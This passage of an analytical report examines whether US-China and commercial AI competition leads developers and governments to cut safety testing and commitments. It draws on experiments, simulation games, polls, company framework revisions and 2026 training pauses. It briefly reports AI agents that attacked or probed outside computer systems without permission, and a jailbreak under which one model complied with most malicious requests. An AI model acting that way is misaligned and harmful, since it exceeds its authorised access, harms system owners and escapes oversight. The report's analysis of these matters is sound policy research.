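Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) argues that two countries only months apart are practically level, and that the rate of progress matters more than the gap on any one day. In 2017 nobody measured America's lead over China in months. If both countries continued at their current rates, Brookings expects the United States would be trying to prove itself China's equal by 2036. That forecast assumes that overtaking is as easy as catching up, which is doubtful if Chinese developers learn partly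 from American models.

The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays constant. In December 2025 the best American model was about 9 points ahead of the best Chinese ones on Epoch's index, and American developers had passed the Chinese score eight months earlier. In 2026 the average gap between closed and open models has been 8 points, or only four months. The two comparisons cover slightly different groups of models, but they suggest that each month of lead came to represent about twice as much progress.

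Aschenbrenner expects a lead in AI to compound, which should widen the gap. In estimates from 2023 to mid-2026, the gap in months stayed level or shrank. The estimates from autumn 2026 show a wider gap, which would be the first sign of compounding if it lasted, but a few months of data are too little to distinguish a trend from the usual cycle of releases.

Test scores also don't measure how long a country takes to turn a model into power. If an air force needs three years to build a new model into its planning and train people to use it, a rival eight months behind in models but faster at adopting them could have the better air force. A model can be used for cyberattacks sooner, because it can start finding flaws in software on the day its developers finish it. The American models that took full control of Chrome's software in about half the tests, while Kimi K3 never did, could give their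 owner a real advantage for several months. Part of that advantage might last longer, since a spy who has already broken into a network can stay there after the rival's models catch up.

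## What experiments, simulation games and surveys show

The best evidence that competition causes people to cut corners comes from other fields, because researchers can't assign some AI laboratories to compete and others to work alone, then compare how carefully they test their models.

### Races to publish in biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which other scientists use to understand diseases and design drugs. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures that scientists deposited in a public database between 1993 and 2018. The database scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the experiment captured.

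The database shows when two teams worked on the same protein at the same time, but scientists respond to the threat of a rival whether or not one exists. Hill and Stein therefore estimated how promising each protein looked by predicting how often others would cite the result. They based these predictions on facts that scientists knew before they started, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared the most promising tenth of proteins with the least promising tenth. Teams working on the most promising proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race than teams working on the least promising ones. They also finished sooner and did worse work.

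To check whether promising proteins were simply harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded consortia tasked with mapping as many proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they had less reason to fear a rival. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins, and the quality of their structures fell much less than at other laboratories. Subtracting the consortia's pattern from that of the other laboratories gives an estimate of the effect of competition alone.

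Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey of 309 structural biologists. They asked them to imagine a project, and told some that a rival was very likely and others that a rival was very unlikely.

| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins, ordinary laboratories | About 2.5 months less (11%) | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the consortia's pattern | Over 4 months less (20%) | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
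| Likely and unlikely rival, randomised survey | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

A fall of 0.4 standard deviations would move an average structure down to about the 34th percentile. That can matter because, by one common standard, about 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures were already too coarse for designing drugs. The survey showed a weaker effect on quality. Scientists who expected a rival planned to finish a third sooner but to skip only a few checks, though they may have been reluctant to admit they would skip more. More than 8,000 researchers in other sciences answered the same questions, and in most fields they also said they would hurry and check less.

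This is good evidence that competition can reduce quality when speed brings rewards and careful work takes time, as is often the case in AI. The biologists were competing for a fairly modest prize. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. If people rush to avoid that penalty, a company or government may rush more to avoid losing a market or a war.

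The comparison is weaker in other ways. A biologist rarely suffers when a structure is somewhat blurred, but an AI company can lose customers if its product fails. Quality also covers more than safety, so a company might rush its documentation without rushing its tests for dangerous abilities. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality in biology by repeating the work, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A developer could likewise repair a flawed chatbot, but nobody could count on repairing a superintelligence that had escaped control.

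### Car inspections, drug reviews and airlines

Regulated industries provide evidence about how competition affects safety rules as well as quality. Victor Bennett and three colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests that more than 11,000 private garages in New York State conducted under state rules. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

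The same problem could arise if AI developers choose and pay their own outside auditors. An auditor known for blocking releases might lose work to one that rarely does. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors to developers or by retesting some models itself. The New York study is weaker evidence on whether developers would neglect safety without such auditors, because a driver wants a certificate and gains little from a stricter test.

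Deadlines can weaken safety reviews even without competition. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) found that drug regulators in several countries approved unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved at those times later had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. A fixed launch date could put similar pressure on the people testing an AI model.

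Aviation shows that more competition need not mean more accidents. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes but kept safety rules that applied to every airline. Competition increased, and the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall. Financial pressure still mattered somewhat. The economist Nancy Rose (1990) found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. Airlines also had decades of crash investigations to learn from, and passengers who would avoid a carrier they thought dangerous. Frontier AI has no comparable body of rules or experience, so the aviation record is better evidence for what common rules can achieve than for what will happen without them.

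### Races in the laboratory

Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex (2019) varied competitive pressure directly in a laboratory experiment. They asked participants to gather pieces of information and then guess which of two answers was correct. Each extra piece made a correct guess more likely but took time. Participants who competed gathered less information and guessed less accurately. The researchers committed to their analysis before collecting the data, so they could not later choose a method that suited their hypothesis.

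Few experiments have studied AI races specifically. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), online participants played two companies developing a technology. In every round, each company chose Safe or Unsafe development after seeing what both had done in the previous round, how far each had progressed and how much risk each had built up. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when they fell behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model of racing teams also predicts that weaker teams take the greatest risks.

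In this experiment, an unsafe company risked harming only itself. That resembles a failed product launch more than a loss of control that would harm every country. A shared danger might lead people to choose differently, as it does in the formal models. The players were also paid volunteers who played for a few minutes, with no colleagues to object, no regulator and no reputation to lose. The experiment supports the claim that being behind tempts people to take risks, but its percentages are probably a poor guide to how often a real laboratory would take them.

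### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games are less controlled, but players can negotiate, spy and change their plans. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams usually represented the United States, China and one technology company from each country. In each two-year turn, a team chose up to two policies and divided its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. It could keep these choices secret. A facilitator decided what happened next, often by rolling dice. The teams were working towards "radically transformative AI", roughly what others call AGI, and had to check whether their system was safe when they deployed it.

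Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, from think tanks, universities, insurance companies and AI companies, among others. Five larger sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. In at least ten games, most of the players already worked on AI development or governance.

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one well-resourced team usually broke the agreement. Company teams stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it in their own research until the last turns. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the leading team a chance to delay deployment because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Theft of research was common, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

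When games ended well, states had usually recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to check each other. Some had paused before reaching the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that each side needed a guarantee that its political system would survive if the other finished first. Without one, war could still break out despite careful safety work, because the losing side feared living under its rival's values. Even after a successful agreement, a dice roll typically decided the ending, because the players might still have failed to make the AI safe.

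Talks that began late, under time pressure, usually failed. This counts somewhat against Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then offer China a share of the benefits.

### How a game can build in its conclusion

The rules of a game can make its players race. The designers of Intelligence Rising wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. They wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. When players found that governments reacted too slowly, this was partly a result of the rules.

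The same is true of broken agreements. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply or defect, and took account of how much effort the teams had put into verification. By asking this way, the facilitator reminded players that they could cheat and let them know that nobody else would hear the answer. A real government that wanted to cheat would have to involve engineers, officials and suppliers, any of whom might refuse or talk. If another designer gave safer systems a larger market share and made secret projects hard to staff, players might compete to be careful, but that result would be no better as evidence about the world.

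The facilitators' judgment affected the results too. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of their account relies on memory. They acknowledge these limits. Most of the sessions were in Britain and the United States, and none took place in China. Their observation that "China" behaved at least as responsibly as "America" therefore mostly reflects how Westerners imagine the Chinese government behaves.

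The refusals to delay deployment are harder to dismiss, because many players were worried about AI and the facilitator explicitly offered them the choice. But the game also set conditions for victory, and no one would die from a bad dice roll. A stronger test would randomly assign similar groups to play with or without inspections, then count how often they kept their agreements. For now, the games are most useful for finding moves that planners may have overlooked, such as an attack by the side that is about to lose.

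### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls in the United States consistently find more support for caution than for speed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was "proven safe and controllable", or should never build it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation.

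That question did not present caution as a trade-off against losing to another country. A few other polls did. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against its rivals. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled people about being first. The 2025 Axios Harris poll mentioned only delayed progress as a drawback of caution.

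| Poll | The cautious answer | The cost or alternative it mentioned | Share choosing caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is safe, or ever | None from foreign competition | 64% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Companies should go slowly and "get it right the first time" | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security | "developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% |
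| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" | Being "the first country to get extremely powerful AI" | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans |

No majority favored racing, even when the question mentioned a race. But these polls can't show how much mentioning a rival changes people's answers, because they also differ in their samples, dates and wording of the cautious option. The AI Policy Institute's question described caution as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so even someone who mainly wanted to beat China had a reason to choose it. A fairer test would ask half the respondents about slowing down, and ask the other half the same question with an added sentence saying that China would continue.

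The Gallup result deserves more weight because one of its sponsors wants the United States to lead. In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Many Americans evidently want both a lead and rules that would slow development. They may believe the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, or they may not have considered the conflict between the two goals.

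Few polls cover cooperation with China, and the most direct one dates from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked roughly 2,000 Americans to judge two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was to work with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. People who supported one policy were hardly less likely to support the other. A poll on only one of them can therefore make the public look hawkish or ready for a treaty, depending on which policy it covers. Neither question shows what people would choose if China demanded limits on American chips in return for inspections.

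### Chinese respondents and AI researchers

Chinese respondents are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. People in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

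People can be optimistic about AI products without supporting a race to superintelligence. When Yi Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences surveyed several hundred people in China in 2023, more than 90 percent wanted ethics and safety rules for large AI models, but far fewer supported pausing the models' development. The respondents were not a representative sample, and good public polling is lacking on whether China should slow down, race or sign a treaty with the United States.

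AI researchers worry about catastrophe but disagree about how fast AI should progress. Roussel and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 percent, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Asked which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one.

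Respondents to that question had to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, so they had no reason to fear that a rival would overtake whoever slowed down. Researchers still did not favour slowing down. Either many of them expect the benefits of faster progress to outweigh the danger, or they doubt that extra time would make AI safer. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, so the results may over-represent or under-represent those who worry most about AI.

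In a 2025 survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 70 percent opposed halting research towards AGI until researchers had fully developed ways to control it. The American public appears to hold the opposite view. The wording explains part of the difference, because "halting research" would stop the respondents' own field, while a ban on building unsafe superhuman AI sounds like a condition on a product. Researchers also know that some of the work needed to control AI is research on advanced AI. But unlike the public, they have careers and funding at stake.

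### From opinion to state behaviour

Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs that a moratorium is becoming more feasible. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned some of the polling. A larger problem is that most polls measure fear of AI but not fear of losing the race, which also matters in the paper's model. The Gallup survey suggests that Americans care a great deal about both.

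Public support for restraint can also be broad without deciding elections. In the early 1980s, about 70 percent or more of Americans favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. President Reagan opposed it but won 49 of the 50 states in 1984, because most people voted on other issues. The movement may still have encouraged him to negotiate with Moscow in his second term, though historians disagree about how much. AI may be a similarly weak electoral issue. Even in Intelligence Rising, where AI transformed society within a few turns, it was the deciding issue in American presidential elections in only a small number of games.

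Public opinion has less direct influence on the Chinese and Russian governments, because voters cannot remove their leaders. An Ipsos survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in the winter of 2020–21 found that most respondents in the United States, China and Russia opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but Russia still rejected a ban.

Polls are better at showing what a democratic leader could do without losing much support. An American president could probably require safety tests, or open talks with China, without much public opposition. The same polls suggest that the president could also spend heavily on staying ahead. Which policy prevails will depend more on officials, legislators and companies, who pay closer attention than most voters and have more to gain or lose. A treaty would also need the support of two thirds of the US Senate, so a minority of senators could defeat one that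 most Americans support.

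## How companies and governments treated safety under competition

Competition reduces safety investment if developers or governments respond to a rival's progress with less testing, weaker commitments or earlier releases, and nothing else explains the change. Ruling out other explanations is the harder part. A company may shorten its tests because it has automated them, and a government may cut rules because it dislikes regulation in general. The order of events and the reasons people gave at the time help to separate these causes, though a company that wants lighter rules has an interest in blaming China for choices it made because of a domestic competitor.

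It also matters which rival people feared. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry. A law that bound both companies could relieve that pressure, but no American law can remove the fear that China will pull ahead.

### Earlier releases and shorter tests

In 2022 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from the public, partly because it might give false or offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and in March Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public. The timing and Google's own words suggest that it was responding to competition from another American company. Google may also have concluded from ChatGPT's popularity that people would tolerate more mistakes than it had assumed.

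DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, had a similar effect two years later. A week after it released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He did not say which ones. On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had tested the tool before launch, but it published the safety report more than three weeks afterwards. Altman's remark is good evidence that DeepSeek's progress sped up OpenAI's schedule, but weak evidence that OpenAI tested less. The threat to OpenAI was that customers would switch to a cheaper product, and a French company could have posed the same threat.

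The best evidence on testing time also concerns OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company gave some testers only days to examine its newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. People who knew about the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made the work faster, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* described a procedure that combined automated tests with in-depth reviews. GPT-4 was also a bigger step beyond its predecessor than most models of 2025, so it would have been reasonable to shorten testing somewhat even without rivals. But automation probably does not explain the whole drop from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months.

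### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework in the same month. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

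A promise to match what others do can encourage restraint, as it does in a trust game. But this clause could let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. If a rival's safeguards rated three out of ten, OpenAI could cut its own from eight to four and still be more protective than the rival. It might also more readily conclude that the cut added little risk, because an equally dangerous system would already be on the market.

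Other companies had similar clauses. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind made its adoption of some safeguards depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. These clauses are direct evidence that developers make their commitments conditional on rivals' behaviour, but not that any developer has yet lowered a safeguard for that reason.

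Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped a promise it had made in its original policy. It had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

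This is the strongest evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because the company gave competition as a reason even though this somewhat hurt its reputation for caution. Anthropic's closest competitors were American, so the pressure was probably more commercial than geopolitical. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was stricter in other respects. It provides for regular reports on the risks of its models and for outside experts to review them, and it has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had never announced a pause under the old promise, so nobody knows whether it would have kept that promise.

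In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two executives justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they said democracies should lead. But military contracts are lucrative and Google's competitors were already seeking them, so commercial interest would explain the change about as well.

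### Money and people

No leading developer publishes safety spending figures that outsiders can compare across companies or over time. In the best-documented case, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to giving it a fifth. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

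Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune later that year that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left the company. This shows disinvestment, but the cause is less clear. OpenAI needed the computing power for products that had to compete with Google's and Anthropic's. Its staff had also fallen out over Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. Some of those who left went to Anthropic, so safety work moved between companies and did not necessarily shrink.

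In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He gave no specific example in the post of a test or safeguard that either company had cut.

### Chinese developers and outside ratings

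Chinese developers compete with each other as well as with American companies. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who makes models run efficiently on chips, wrote in September 2026 that AI would soon do his work as well as he could. He expected other companies' models to end his career even if he slowed down, so he felt he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so his reasons for continuing combined commercial and geopolitical fears.

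Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but most have published less about their tests than the leading American developers. DeepSeek released R1 without reporting tests for dangerous abilities, then published some safety results in September 2025. That month CAISI reported that a version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Competition may be part of the reason, but DeepSeek also had far fewer staff and much less money than OpenAI.

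The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices.

| Company | Country | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C− | C |
| xAI | United States | D | D |
| Meta | United States | D | D |
| Zhipu | China | F | D |
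| DeepSeek | China | F | D |
| Alibaba | China | Not graded | D− |

No grade fell between the two rounds, although competition was intense throughout. The panel relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a higher grade may reflect better documentation rather than safer practices. In both rounds, no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe that could threaten human survival.

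The American companies faced much the same market, yet their grades ranged from C+ to D, so competition alone does not determine how much a company invests in safety. The three best grades went to companies with some of the best models. This may be because leaders can be more cautious than laggards, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, or because large customers prefer suppliers that look safe. Nine of the twelve leading developers set thresholds at which a model needs extra precautions, but they use no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

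### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed valuable work while rivals continued theirs.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
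| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved with no new date |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks |

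Most of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents attacked or probed outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

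These pauses show that a company can slow down under competition. They are weaker evidence that competition has no effect, because the companies might have stopped sooner or for longer without rivals. Caution was also partly in the companies' commercial interest, because after the incidents they risked lawsuits, investigations and losing customers.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said no incident had prompted it. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival was three months behind, a six-week delay could halve Anthropic's lead.

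Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 more, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It kept smaller research projects going, which would recover some of the lost time. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, so it could afford a delay better than most companies. In February its executives had argued that it would not help for Anthropic to stop alone. By November it had more money, and its main rival had recently paused too.

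Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. If it trained such a model every three months, the wait would keep the newest model out of that research about 15 percent of the time. Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit.

### Competing to be safer

Competition might also increase safety investment, an effect Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains how he thinks it works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

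The history of safety frameworks gives this some support. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. Companies copied the conditional clauses as well as the safeguards. GovAI notes that these frameworks later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But governments had also been asking companies for them, notably before the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, so competition for staff and reputation was only one cause.

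Amodei admits that the approach works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate for superintelligence, getting rivals to copy them does little to offset the harm of making them hurry. Staff and customers can reward a company for visible precautions, but they are less able to judge whether those precautions would control a much more capable system.

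### Slowing down while staying ahead

Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reported that in January 2026 Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he had decided that they were moving too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the summer's incidents might have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. Amodei linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to a letter of the same name from industry employees. The letter is evidence of concern inside the companies, but its signatories do not decide when their employers train or release models.

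Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. American competition law may forbid some such agreements, so they would need the government's help.
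3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

The first two steps mainly address commercial pressure, because companies that slow down together keep their relative positions. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei accepts that China limits this approach, since American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones. He therefore wants the United States to protect and widen its lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop smuggling and block remote access to data centres.

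The plan needs both parts because American developers who slow down can gain no more time than their lead before China catches up. Suppose they are seven months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. China draws level after 14 months. By then the Americans have made seven months' worth of progress, so they have gained seven months for safety work. If they slow down more, China catches up sooner, but the time gained is still seven months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months.

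The calculation changes if Chinese progress depends on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers slowed to three quarters of theirs, China would need 28 months to close a seven-month gap, and the Americans would gain 14 months. These speeds are only illustrative, but they show how the United States could slow down and stay ahead. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which would help it recover lost ground.

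The plan may also give China a stronger reason to race. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, makes the same objection using Roussel and colleagues' model. Amodei assumes a world in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. In the model, the laggard's greater fear of catastrophe ends that situation, and a shortage of chips does not.

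The earlier example of two unequal states supports this. If the leader's chance of winning an even contest rises from 90 to 99 percent, the laggard still races against a cautious leader unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 4.9 times as bad as winning would be good, up from 4.3 times. But when only the laggard races, its chance of winning falls from 50 to about 8 percent, and its chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 7.5 to just over 1 percent. Chip controls could therefore reduce the danger if China races without making China more willing to be cautious.

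Amodei's rivals Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued against a slowdown two days earlier. The New Indian Express columnist observed that none of the three endorsements named a rate of progress, so they required no sacrifice. He also claimed that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company had telephoned Trump to block a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went a little further by proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

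*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Rules that hold every company to the same pace would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, and controls on China would hurt some of its cheapest competitors. That is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the rules. But this kind of self-interest does not explain the November delay, which applied only to Anthropic.

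### Washington's reasons for lighter rules

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and sustain the country's "global AI dominance". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The administration's Action Plan called for lighter regulation in July, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome rules to win a race against adversaries.

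Rivalry with China was a prominent reason for these decisions, but probably not the only one. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", in a passage that did not mention China. Technology companies and investors had lobbied for lighter rules, and the administration also cut regulation in industries where China is barely a competitor. The China argument made these decisions easier to defend, but many might have happened without it.

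The inference is stronger for Trump's reply to Amodei. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI wins". Company lobbying explains his refusal less easily because the leading companies were asking for limits by then, although Huang and others still opposed a slowdown.

Fear of a rival can also lead a government to restrict AI. By Parekh's count, the US government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026, then limited access to OpenAI's models too. Trying to keep a technology from China may delay its release as effectively as worrying about accidents.

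### The Pentagon's view of risk

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 contains the clearest official statement that speed should come before safety. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, described military AI as a race and wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy aimed to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that could waive many of the department's own requirements.

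This is strong evidence of geopolitical pressure, because Hegseth compared the two risks directly and chose speed. It shows policy more than conduct, since the armed forces may miss the 30-day goal or test carefully anyway. A 2023 directive still required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The goal also connects commercial and geopolitical pressure. If a company shortens its tests to beat a rival, and the Pentagon adopts the model a month later to beat China, neither may have had time to find a serious fault.

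In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests of weapons from 94 staff to 46. He said the office duplicated other work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The cut reduced investment in safety, but there is little reason to attribute it to competition with China.

The Pentagon also clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and in March 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the company. OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute, and said that its contract contained similar limits. A government can press a supplier much harder when a competitor is ready to take the contract, so competition between American companies weakens their resistance to a demand that officials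 justify by competition with China.

### The accord and the states

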